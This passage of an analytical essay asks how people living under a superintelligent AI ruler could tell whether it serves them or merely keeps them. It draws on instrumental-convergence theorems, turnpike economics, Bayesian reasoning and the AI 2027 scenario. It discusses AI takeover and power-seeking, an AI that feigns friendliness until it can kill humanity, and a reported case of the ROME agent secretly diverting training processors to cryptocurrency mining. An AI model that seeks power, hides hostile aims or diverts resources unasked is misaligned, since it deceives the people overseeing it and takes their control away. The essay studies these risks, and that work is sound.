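The ruler might also suspect that it is in a simulation run to see how it treats people. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007, the earliest version he knows of. Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". In Christiano's version, a civilisation that survived would simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had beaten humanity, and offer them resources if they behaved kindly.

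*Alignment by default*, an online essay, argues that sparing people takes so few of the ruler's resources that even a very small chance of being tested in a simulation would make it worthwhile. Suppose the reward for passing the test is worth as much to the ruler as the Sun's whole output. Sparing Earth is then worthwhile if the ruler thinks it has more than about one chance in two billion of earning that reward.

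One objection is that the ruler would know nothing about the people running the simulation. They might want it to kill everyone, perhaps because they were testing characters for a video game. If the ruler thought this was as likely as their wanting it to be kind, the two possibilities would cancel out. The argument therefore works only if the ruler thinks a test of kindness is at least slightly more likely than a test of cruelty. That may well be true, since civilisations have an obvious reason to encourage kindness in AIs that might otherwise destroy them. Soares has argued against relying on such arguments, and Greenblatt finds it unclear how they work out.

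### A productive population

The ruler might need neither aliens nor simulators if people produced something it wanted. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the paper mentioned earlier on whether an AI would trade with people or rob them, Thompson (2025) works out when this would protect them. The AI in his model gives human welfare no weight at all. When it has no rivals and people cannot escape, it chooses between stealing everything they have and taxing them. Stealing brings in S at first, but people then have less reason to work, so it brings in only s in every later period. Taxing brings in T each time, which is less than S but more than s. The AI taxes if

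δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience, and a δ of 0.9 means it values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If, for illustration, stealing brings in 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing brings in 30 a year, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

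A ruler with this motive might treat people rather well. Thompson notes that it could promise a fixed tax rate and a fair hearing before it took anything, because people work harder when they trust such limits. Even if it enslaved them, it would provide healthcare, food and education whenever these increased what it could extract over the long run. A patient slave-owner could therefore also provide good hospitals, good schools and a reliable legal system.

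The model depends on people producing something worth the ruler's trouble. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. For example, a superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans so it could concentrate on interstellar engineering. Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that comparative advantage assumes both parties will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after people invented cars, but their work did not always earn enough to pay for their hay. Similarly, a ruler might get more from Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to people and taxing them.

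Thompson's choice between stealing and taxing leaves out the option of replacing people altogether. People could partly check whether a ruler keeps them for what they produce by looking at what it takes from them. If it takes no goods or labour, it is not keeping them for either, though it might still want something they would not notice giving, such as data about their behaviour.

### If the ruler expects an audit

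Ford claims that even a selfish AI would behave well if it expected older civilisations to audit it. This is easier to believe because sparing Earth would require the ruler to give up only a tiny share of its resources. If it would lose everything by failing an audit, sparing Earth is worthwhile even if it thinks the chance of an audit is one in a billion. But the auditors would have to care how it treats humans, and Bostrom allows that the most powerful beings in the cosmos might share no norms.

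If the claim is true, it is good news for people's safety and bad news for their attempts to understand the ruler. Suppose that a steward would treat people well with probability 0.95, and that a selfish ruler would do so with probability 0.1 if it expected no audit. Good treatment then multiplies the odds in favour of a steward by 9.5. But if the selfish ruler expects an audit, its probability of treating people well might also rise to 0.95, and the ratio falls to 1. (These numbers are illustrative.)

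An expected audit would also spoil one of the better ways to learn about someone, watching them when they think they are alone. The shirker who stages a trip to the pharmacy for his colleague will probably stop pretending once the colleague has gone. A ruler that expected older civilisations to examine its whole record would have to behave well everywhere. If people observed a remote project without the ruler's knowledge and found nothing cruel there, they still could not tell whether the ruler was kind or afraid of the auditors.

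### Why a share does not measure care

A ruler that gives people a billionth of its resources does not necessarily care about them a billionth as much as it cares about everything else. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected to a similar step there, from "slight caring" to a slight share of resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than filling 1 per cent of your pantry with apples, unless you like variety or get tired of peaches.

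The reader also pointed out that a billionth of all reachable resources could be an entire galaxy. An AI might prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, yet prefer a hundred billion extra suns to keeping the humans. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that share of its resources, however much the AI had. He thinks this kind of kindness is fairly natural, since even among people who try to do the most good, most would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. Another participant thought it very unlikely that an advanced AI would be so insensitive to scale.

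How much a sacrifice reveals depends on how the ruler's satisfaction grows with its resources. Another reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. This is linear utility, because the millionth star is worth as much as the first. The AI would lose 8 × 10⁹ units by killing all eight billion people, as much as it would gain from eight million stars. It would therefore give up one star to save humanity. But a galaxy of a hundred billion stars is worth 10¹⁴ units, 12,500 times as much as everyone on Earth, so it would kill them all for a galaxy. One star and one galaxy are each a billionth or less of what it could reach. If a ruler with linear utility had given up a galaxy to spare humanity, people could conclude that it valued each of them at more than 12 stars.

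The same generosity means much less if the ruler's own wants saturate quickly, so that more resources soon stop making much difference to it. Suppose that it divides the Sun's output between a private project, which gets a share m, and people, who get the rest. Its utility is

U = (1 − e^(−1000m)) + 0.01 × (1 − m)

The first term is its satisfaction with the project, which is 99.995 per cent complete once it has 1 per cent of the Sun. The second term is its interest in people. Even if it gave them everything, this would be worth only a hundredth as much to it as finishing the project. To find the best division, we look for the point where a little more energy would be equally valuable in either use:

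1000 × e^(−1000m) = 0.01

This gives m ≈ 0.0115, so the ruler keeps about 1.2 per cent of the Sun's output and gives people 98.8 per cent. It would still abandon people if it had to choose between them and the project, though they might take its generosity for devotion.

For a similar reason, a ruler that cares greatly about people might give them only a tiny share, because there may be a limit to how much energy can do for them. Suppose that a ruler has linear utility for its other projects, but that each hundred-billionth of the Sun's output it gives to people closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap between their present lives and the best lives energy can provide. By the same kind of calculation, a ruler that values closing the whole gap ten times as much as everything else it could do with the Sun should give them about 2.8 parts in ten billion. A ruler that values this only a millionth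 as much as everything else should give them about 1.2 parts in ten billion. (These figures are also illustrative.) The first ruler cares ten million times as much as the second, but would give people less than two and a half times as much energy.

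## Why would rulers with opposite aims expand in the same way at first?

To use most of the Sun's light, a ruler must first build factories, then use them to make the machines that collect the light. A steward and a keeper would both have to do this. If they did it in a similar order and at a similar speed, people could watch the construction for decades without learning which of the two ruled them.

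### Goals that help with most other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that highly intelligent AIs would tend to seek power even if their goals were very different. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence generalizes this idea. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations.

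Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates for goals that agents with different final aims would share. One is survival, because an agent can do little for its aims once someone has destroyed it. Another is keeping those aims unchanged. If someone changed an AI that wanted more paperclips into one that wanted fewer, there would probably be fewer paperclips. Other candidates are gaining resources, information and intelligence, and keeping options open. Tarsney notes that many if not all of these are forms of power.

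### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and follows the route that brings the most reward over time. They define an agent's power as how well it could do on average across many possible reward functions:

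POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R is a reward function, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. V\* is the most reward that an agent with that R could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its present state. The fraction in front turns a total over all future time into an average per step.

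Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With 99 states to choose from, its power is 0.99. By this measure, a store of metal that could become any of 99 structures gives a ruler more power than a finished structure that the ruler cannot take apart.

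The theorem compares two actions. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, the agent could do everything after the first action that it could do after the second, and perhaps more, and that no other action leads to the states in question. Then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

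For example, a patient ruler can make some metal into a monument now, or cast it into ingots and later make either a telescope or a habitat. The three objects are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in an order we don't know. The monument is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so the ingots are the better choice in the other four.

This argument doesn't require the agent to have human-like ambitions, since the result follows from how the environment is laid out. But it assumes that the agent behaves optimally, and it applies only to pairs of actions whose options match up in this way. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

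### Objections to the convergence thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values gives a man who would rather rob her, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Likewise, an AI that has learned its values from reasonably good training may be unlikely to end up with the reverse values.

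Thorstad also shows that the number of states depends on how one describes the world. Turner and colleagues treat being switched off as a single state, which is why most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps that is right, in which case people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or perhaps a clever AI would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI would do.

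An agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it, or may not pursue it very far. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that to show AI threatens humanity, someone would have to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. He finds no good argument for this in the works he examines.

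A ruler already holds final power over people, so doubts about whether an AI would seize that power no longer matter here. Thorstad's argument is still relevant to how much more the ruler would take. A steward might leave Mars alone because people liked it as it was, even though its metal would be useful. But the comparison between a steward and a keeper only requires that both want a great deal of energy and matter in the end and would get it by similar means, so we don't need to count all possible goals.

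Tarsney's model avoids some of the assumptions that Turner and colleagues make. His agent can have any ranking of final outcomes, and he asks what it would do if that ranking were random. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. However, he proves that in many situations one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Suppose a ruler can have either a large supply of metal now and of energy later, or the energy now and the metal later. If it wants to build habitats, it may prefer to get the metal first, and if it wants to run computations, it may prefer to get the energy first. Neither choice clearly gives it more power, so the convergence thesis does not predict what it will do.

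Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and a ruler is such an agent. People would therefore learn little about the ruler's aims from its expansion. They would learn more from choices that depend on what it wants, such as the choice between metal and energy.

### Two rulers and one path

Economists who study growth explain more precisely why planners with different goals would expand in the same way at first. Suppose that two rulers each start with one machine and plan 40 years ahead. Each year, a machine can either build a copy of itself or turn itself into a finished product. One ruler wants habitats where people can live freely, and the other wants laboratories for studying people.

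A machine that becomes a habitat in the first year yields one habitat. If it and its copies keep copying themselves for 39 years and then all become habitats, they yield about 550 billion. The same is true of laboratories, so both rulers should only make more machines until the last year.

| End of year | Ruler that wants habitats | Ruler that wants laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 machines | 1,024 machines |
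| 20 | About 1 million machines | About 1 million machines |
| 39 | About 550 billion machines | About 550 billion machines |
| 40 | About 550 billion habitats | About 550 billion laboratories |

If the first ruler turned half its machines into habitats after year 20, it would gain about half a million habitats early but lose about 275 billion at the end. If the plan lasted 400 years, the two rulers would look the same for the first 399 years.

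### Turnpike theory

Real industries need many kinds of capital, such as steel, trucks and chips, and some mixes of them grow faster than others. In 1958, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that a planner who wants as much as possible of a particular mix of goods at a distant date should first move towards the mix that grows fastest, stay close to it for most of the time, and turn towards the goods it wants only near the end. Economists call the fastest-growing path a turnpike, after American toll roads, because a driver on a long journey will go out of her way to join a fast road even if neither her home nor her destination is on it.

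In the original theorem, which covered an economy with two sectors, the planner spends only a small fraction of a long plan away from the turnpike. In 1961, Roy Radner proved a stronger version, in which the number of years away has a fixed limit, however long the plan is. He did this by adding up the value that a planner loses by straying.

To see how it works, suppose that the best mix of capital doubles every year, while any mix noticeably different from it grows by a factor of at most 1.8. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Joining the turnpike wastes half of the ruler's capital, and leaving it at the end wastes half of what it has by then. A ruler that starts with one unit and takes the turnpike for T years therefore ends up with 2^T / 4. One that spends τ of those years away from it can end up with at most 2^(T−τ) × 1.8^τ. If this second plan is the best one available,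 it must do at least as well as the first:

2^(T−τ) × 1.8^τ ≥ 2^T / 4

Dividing both sides by 2^T gives

0.9^τ ≥ 1/4

so τ can be at most 13 years. The length of the plan has dropped out. In a plan of 20 years, the ruler could spend most of its time away from the turnpike, but in one of 400 years it could spend only about 3 per cent. HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, an online guide to the theory, illustrates the same pattern in an economy with one good. The further away the final date is, the more the best path resembles the path of a planner with no final date at all.

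A superintelligent ruler would presumably keep inventing better machines, so the fastest-growing mix would keep changing. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proves turnpike theorems for an economy that changes over time, and his proofs do not require a steady mix to exist. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, also allows production possibilities to change, and finds that under certain conditions the range of prices consistent with efficient paths shrinks towards zero. Efficient planners with different aims would then come to value a chip at the same amount of steel. However, McKenzie's model leaves out uncertainty, and two rulers with different beliefs about future inventions might expand differently even if they wanted the same thing.

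The planners in Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's work and in Radner's care only about what they have at the end, so technology alone determines the turnpike. Economists have also proved turnpike theorems for planners that care about what they consume along the way, but those turnpikes also depend on the planner's tastes. Two rulers with opposite aims would therefore expand alike only to the extent that both were willing to delay consumption.

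### Impatience and people living now

A little impatience makes almost no difference. In the example with the copying machines, a ruler that values later habitats less should still wait as long as a habitat next year is worth more than half as much to it as a habitat now.

A ruler might instead want some of its final goods every year. Suppose each doubling of what it uses in a year adds the same amount to its satisfaction, and it gives next year's satisfaction β times the weight of this year's. If reinvested capital doubles every year, the ruler's best long-term plan is to use a fraction 1 − β of its capital each year and reinvest the rest, so its capital grows by a factor of 2β a year. The last column below shows how long its energy supply would take to grow from humanity's present supply to the Sun's whole output if it grew at the same rate as its capital.

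| β | Capital used each year | Time to double | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the end | None | 1 year | 44.2 years |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 year and 5 days | 44.8 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.18 years | 52.1 years |
| 0.7 | 30% | 2.06 years | 91.0 years |

People could not easily tell the first two rulers apart. If they could compare the third with the first, they might notice that it was slower, but they would see only one ruler and would not know how fast it could have grown. A doubling time of 1.18 years could mean that the ruler used a tenth of its capital every year for something it valued, or just that its factories were a little less efficient.

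Care for people living now would slow a steward's expansion in much the same way as impatience. If the ruler starts with humanity's present energy supply and doubles it every year, it could give each person the generous allotment of 10 megawatts in year 13, but that would take just over half of its energy and set it back by about 13 months. By year 19, the same allotment would take less than 1 per cent of its energy and set it back by about four days. In general, giving away a share x of everything once sets the ruler back by log₂(1/(1 − x)) doublings, so giving away half would delay it by only one year.

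A steward would have a reason to hurry, because many people would die between year 13 and year 19. But the things that would help them most, such as medicine and safety, probably take much less than 10 megawatts per person. The steward could provide those from the beginning and leave luxuries until energy was plentiful. It might also want room for a very large future population, which would give it as strong a reason to expand as any keeper has.

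### How long the shared path lasts

Within the solar system, the doubling has to stop after about 44 rounds, when the ruler is collecting all the sunlight. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in 2025, says that today's economy doubles about every twenty years. At that rate, the ruler would reach the limit in nearly 900 years. The scenario supposes that a robot economy run by superintelligences could double in about a year. The ruler would then reach the limit in about 44 years, within the lifetimes of some people alive at the start.

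A ruler could then go on to other stars, but it could not keep doubling every year for long. Even at nearly the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of the time. Once its probes were on their way, most of the Sun's energy might do little to speed them up, so the ruler would lose less by spending that energy on things it valued for their own sake. Those uses could become visible at home while its expansion elsewhere was only beginning. But it might still save energy, for example to use in the very distant future.

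### Rulers that do not expand

Some rulers might never follow this shared path of expansion. A ruler that wanted to study human society in its natural state might need only a few satellites and some computers. Taking Mercury apart could spoil the study, because it would change what people thought about. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* supposes that advanced civilisations might save matter and energy until the universe is colder. A ruler might do the same, and it would look modest to people on Earth.

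Even the wish to keep options open can favour restraint, because a ruler that leaves a planet whole can still take it apart later, but might not be able to put it back together. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options, because it could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

A steward might hold back for better reasons. It might think that the planets belong to everyone and wait for people to decide what to do with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a steward would expand with probability 0.8 and a keeper with probability 0.9. Seeing a ruler expand would then multiply the odds that it is a steward by 0.89, which hardly changes them, while seeing it hold back would double them. If we swap the two probabilities, seeing it hold back would halve the odds instead. Until people have some reason to think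 that stewards are more or less likely than keepers to hold back, they cannot tell whether restraint is evidence of a steward or a keeper.

### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AIs become superintelligent. The story splits into two endings when the company's overseers learn that its best AI may be working against them. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. In the "slowdown" ending, they go back to a safer system and build a superintelligence loyal to a committee of executives and officials.

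In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI runs special economic zones full of new factories. The factories make some consumer goods and some weapons, but they mostly build more industrial capacity. The slowdown ending has the same kind of zones and the same estimates of how fast a robot economy could grow.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | Itself | A committee of executives and officials |
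| Robot production in 2028 | A million a month by the end of the year | A projected million a month by the middle of the year |
| People who lose their jobs | Happy to be replaced | Happy to be replaced |
| Living standards in 2029 | Cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income | Cures for many diseases and a generous basic income |
| 2030 | The AI kills humanity | People begin to settle the solar system |

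These similarities are not evidence that real AIs would behave alike, because the same people wrote both endings and reused whole passages. They call the scenario their best guess, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also compare predicting what such AIs would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Both endings also include an arms race with China, which gives any AI a reason to build quickly that a ruler without rivals would not have.

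The race ending also shows how growth can cause rulers with different aims to stop acting alike early on. By 2030, the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean, and the only room left on Earth is where people live. The AI builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills them. It doesn't preserve people for some purpose, as a keeper would, though it scans their brains as they die and later breeds human-like creatures that approve of its work. If it had moved its industry into space sooner, people might have lived alongside it for much longer without discovering what it wanted.

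Before the killing, people in the story trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, but they have no more reason to trust it after a year than they had on the first day. The AI is waiting until it is almost certain to win, and a friendly AI would also let those weeks pass quietly, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Quiet weeks would be evidence of friendliness if a hostile AI were equally likely to strike at any time. If it had a 2 per cent chance of striking each week, for example, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of staying quiet for 50 weeks, so 50 quiet weeks would multiply the odds in favour of a friendly AI by about 2.7.

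## Which uses of the surplus would tell the aims apart?

Once a ruler stops copying its machines, it has to use them for something, and rulers with different aims should start to build different things. "Steward" and "keeper" each cover many possible aims, so the table below compares five more specific rulers. Its entries are guesses at what each aim would lead to, and other guesses would be reasonable.

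| What the ruler wants | Builds | Leaves idle | Opens to inspection | When its plans and human wishes collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To serve the people now alive | Hospitals, habitats and whatever else people ask for | Most of the surplus, unless people want it | Everything people can safely see | Gives way, unless people would harm each other |
| To create vast numbers of happy minds | Computers around the star | As little as possible | Perhaps the lives of the minds inside | Refuses anything that would mean many fewer minds |
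| To conserve nature and the stars | Very little | The planets, the Sun and other stars | Nearly everything, since there is little to see | Stops people from mining or settling wild places |
| Something unrelated to humans, with token care for them | Whatever its main project needs, perhaps computers | Earth and its sunlight | Little beyond Earth | Grants small requests and refuses large ones |
| Human approval | Things that impress people | Whatever people would hate to see used | Whatever looks good | Gives way in public, or changes what people want |

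The ruler that serves living people is a steward. The one that wants approval is a keeper, because it values people for their opinion of it and has a strong reason to steer that opinion. The other three are harder to classify. For example, a ruler that wants happy minds might care a lot about human wellbeing but little about human freedom.

Telescopes might show people what a ruler builds and what it leaves idle, but both can mislead them about its aims. A ruler that left every planet untouched would have to stop people from settling Mars, though it might look like the gentlest of the five. A ruler that served living people would let them settle there.

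### A star system full of computers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a reason why a very generous ruler might surround a star with computers. Bostrom cites an estimate that one star could support 10⁴² computing operations per second, and says a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. Bostrom supposes that it could support only about 10¹⁰ people with ordinary bodies. A ruler that valued every happy life equally, in a body or in a computer, would therefore give up about a million billion minds for each person it supported in an ordinary body.

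Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives. He writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". Someone who isn't a strict utilitarian and values friendship or beauty can also accept his argument, as long as they count each life fully no matter how many others there are, and count later lives as much as earlier ones.

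A ruler with only token care for humans might want the same computers to prove theorems or to plan its expansion. It could leave Earth its tiny share of the sunlight and use the rest. People on Earth would see a star surrounded by machinery, with a small gap to let their sunlight through, just as they would under a generous ruler that used the computers to run 10²⁵ happy lives.

The size of the human share might not tell the aims apart either. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. They would need fewer resources to support them and could think thousands of times faster, and their designers could free them from the boredom that limits human pleasures. The paper compares giving humans everything, giving digital minds everything, and giving digital minds 99.99 per cent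 and humans 0.01 per cent. On a view that counts only total wellbeing, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

If a ruler kept 99.99 per cent of the Sun's output for its computers and divided the rest equally among people, each person would get about 4.7 × 10¹² watts, a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. But people who knew only the ruler's share could easily take this for contempt.

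A ruler that cared only about total wellbeing would not split resources between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that under simple utilitarianism, humans should give everything to the digital minds and perish, unless they were still useful. If a ruler creates happy minds and also lets people live, it probably has some other concern, such as a worry that its ethics might be wrong.

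Two of the other rulers could also end up with a star system full of computers. A ruler that served people now alive might build them because those people asked for them. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less money, but suggests that future technology might let people use resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. A ruler that wanted approval might find it easier to create admirers on computers than to win over existing humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone could design a mind whose only wish was that a particular red button be pressed at least once. Designing one that admired its maker would presumably be no harder.

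The design of the ruler's computers would not show whether it was benevolent. A benevolent ruler should build enormous numbers of tiny minds if a mind's wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources it uses as it gets larger, and a few gigantic minds if wellbeing grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom leave open which is right, so nobody can say in advance what a computer for happy minds should look like.

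Leaving a star untouched could also fit more than one aim. Bostrom calculates that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A ruler with that aim might leave the Sun alone for a very long time while it checked its plans, and people would probably think it loved nature. A ruler that cared mainly about people now alive would have more reason to hurry, because they might die before the benefits arrived.

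### Would a decent ruler leave the Sun alone?

Taking the Sun apart would be more drastic than collecting its light. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years, and a sufficiently advanced ruler could turn that matter into computers or save it as fuel. Some people who write about superintelligence think even a good ruler would do this. The ruler could light Earth with an artificial sun that looked the same from the ground and used less than a billionth of the real one's output.

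Others find the idea of dismantling the Sun horrifying. They expect that most people will want to keep living on Earth under the real Sun, and can't imagine a fair vote going in favor of removing it. If they are right, a ruler that dismantled the Sun would probably be something like a fanatical dictator. They also think a great future is possible without dismantling the Sun, since a ruler could take apart Alpha Centauri instead, or remove a thousandth of the Sun's mass without affecting life on Earth. Defenders reply that majorities often oppose changes that turn out to be worth making, such as denser housing.

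It isn't clear what a conservationist ruler should do with the Sun. One argument is that a ruler can turn its machines into something else later but can never recover sunlight that has escaped into space, so anyone who dislikes irreversible loss should take the Sun apart as soon as possible. The reply is that conservation means letting natural things continue as they are. A compromise would be to remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass, so that it burns much longer as a small red star, and use mirrors to keep Earth bright. A ruler that loved stars might therefore still carry out an enormous engineering project on the Sun.

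This disagreement weakens the evidence, because an observer has to average over the views of what a steward would do. Suppose a steward would dismantle the Sun with probability 0.8 on one view and 0.02 on the other, and the observer finds the two views equally plausible. The average is 0.41. If a keeper would do it with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and the observer learns almost nothing from the event. Someone certain of the first view would take the same event as evidence of a steward, while someone certain of the second would take it as strong evidence of a keeper.

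Knowing whether the ruler asked people first and waited for an answer would be more informative. Both sides of the dispute could agree that a steward, which values human freedom, would be more likely than a keeper to do that.

### The human share of output

Some people might prefer to watch a single number, such as humans' share of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power. As AI replaces human labour, economies and states would need people less and have less reason to serve them. A fall in humans' share of the economy might then be an early warning of this loss of influence.

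The warning would come too late under a ruler, because the ruler already holds final power and needs little or nothing that people produce. The share would also fall even if people were doing very well, because it mostly measures how fast the rest of the ruler's economy has grown. In the earlier example of a ruler that doubles its energy supply every year, a constant allotment of 10 megawatts per person shrinks from just over half of the ruler's energy in year 13 to 0.0004 per cent in year 30.

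How much people control without the ruler's permission would be a better indicator. A town with its own power station and the right to refuse visitors is more independent than a much richer town whose power the ruler could cut off.

### Habitats that people can visit

Suppose the ruler builds large space habitats where humans live, and anyone on Earth may visit any of them. A steward might build them with probability 0.4. The figure is well below 1 because many stewards would prefer to build computers, or would find that people were happy on Earth. A keeper might build them with probability 0.05, since most keepers have no use for people spread across many places and talking freely to visitors. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

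The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. If people thought beforehand that a steward and a keeper were equally likely, the odds of a steward become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. If they started with odds of 1 to 10, the odds become 8 to 10, a probability of about 44 per cent, so a suspicious person could see the habitats and still think a keeper more likely.

They would learn much less from the absence of habitats. The probability of building none is 0.6 for a steward and 0.95 for a keeper, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.63, and the probability that the ruler is a steward would fall only from 50 to 39 per cent.

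A first habitat would multiply the odds by 8, but a second would multiply them by less, because a ruler that has already designed and built one may well build more whatever its reasons. If the chance of a second, given the first, is 0.9 for both a steward and a keeper, the second leaves the odds unchanged.

The figure for keepers averages over keepers with very different aims. Suppose one keeper in ten wants approval and would build the habitats with probability 0.4, because people would love them, while the others would do so with probability 0.011. The average is still about 0.05. But after people see the habitats, approval-seekers account for about 80 per cent of the remaining probability of a keeper. Seeing the habitats rules out most other keepers but doesn't help people tell a steward from a ruler that wants to be liked. If other keepers also built habitats to look good, the ratio would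 be lower still.

### Conflicts of interest

Habitats may take so little of the surplus that the ruler barely notices, so it reveals more when people want something it would otherwise have used for its own plans. Suppose it has half built a ring of machines to collect 1 per cent of the Sun's light, and people ask it to stop because the ring spoils the night sky. If it wants as much energy as it can get and values their wishes at a billionth of the Sun's output, it will finish the ring.

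A ruler that wants as many happy minds as possible will also refuse to take the ring down. By Bostrom's figures, 1 per cent of a star could support 10²³ minds, and it would be strange to deny them all a life for the sake of a view. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the ruler is indifferent, because it may be refusing for the benefit of those minds. But if the ruler takes the ring down, people can largely rule out both this aim and a desire for energy combined with only slight care for people.

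The conflict has to be real, because a ruler can easily give up a project it never wanted, and people would know what it wanted mainly from what it told them. Abandoning something the ruler has spent years building is therefore better evidence than cancelling something it has only announced.

A ruler that wants approval would take the ring down too. To tell it from a steward, people need a case where the popular choice is bad for them. Suppose everyone loves a new drug that will shorten their lives by ten years. A steward would warn them, even if they resented it. But a far-sighted approval-seeker would also warn them if they would eventually discover the harm and blame the ruler. It would stay silent only if they were never going to find out, and then they could not use its silence as evidence.

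People might learn more about the ruler's aims by watching for changes in themselves. A ruler that wants approval could make people easier to please, for example by changing what schools teach them to expect. If each generation were happier with the ruler than the last, despite having less freedom, that would be a reason to suspect the ruler of doing this. To notice the change, people would need records of what earlier generations thought, kept where the ruler could not edit them.

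### Spending with no stated purpose

People could also compare what the ruler uses with what it says it needs. Suppose it claimed to be collecting all the Sun's light so that ten trillion people could live in space with 10 megawatts each. Those people would need 10²⁰ watts, about one four-millionth of the Sun's output, so the stated purpose would explain almost none of the energy it collected.

A steward might have purposes that people could not understand, just as a dog can't understand why its owner takes it to the vet. Unexplained energy use is therefore weaker evidence than a false explanation. The check also works only for purposes that need a definite amount of energy. If the ruler said it was doing mathematics, any amount of energy use would be consistent with that explanation.

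Developers have already caught an AI system using resources for something nobody had asked for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team working with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Alibaba's security systems flagged suspicious network traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept coming back, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. They then found from its logs that it had started the activity itself. The team reports that ROME had diverted some of the processors to mining, which was neither part of its task nor needed to complete it.

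The evidence that ROME took the processors is fairly strong, because the network alerts, the training records and the agent's logs agree, but its motive is much less clear. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools. Matching times and commands doesn't show whether the agent wanted money, or what for. An economist with a perfect record of how the processors were used couldn't tell from it either.

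The team also had a monitoring system that the agent did not run. People under a ruler would need something similar, such as their own measurements of how much light it collected, to detect a gap between its reported and actual use of resources.

### Access to the contents of computation

If a ruler surrounds the Sun with computers, people could learn most about its aims by finding out what the computers are doing. Random inspections might be enough to check a specific claim. Suppose the ruler says all its computers run happy minds, but 1 per cent of them do something else. If inspectors choose 300 at random and can recognise what they find, the chance that they find no exceptions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

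The inspectors could probably tell a theorem-prover from a simulated city, but they might not be able to tell whether anyone in the city was conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, but note that extremely simple programs seem to satisfy many theories of consciousness once those theories are precise enough to apply to computers. Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle much, since the ruler could have designed them to say that they were happy.

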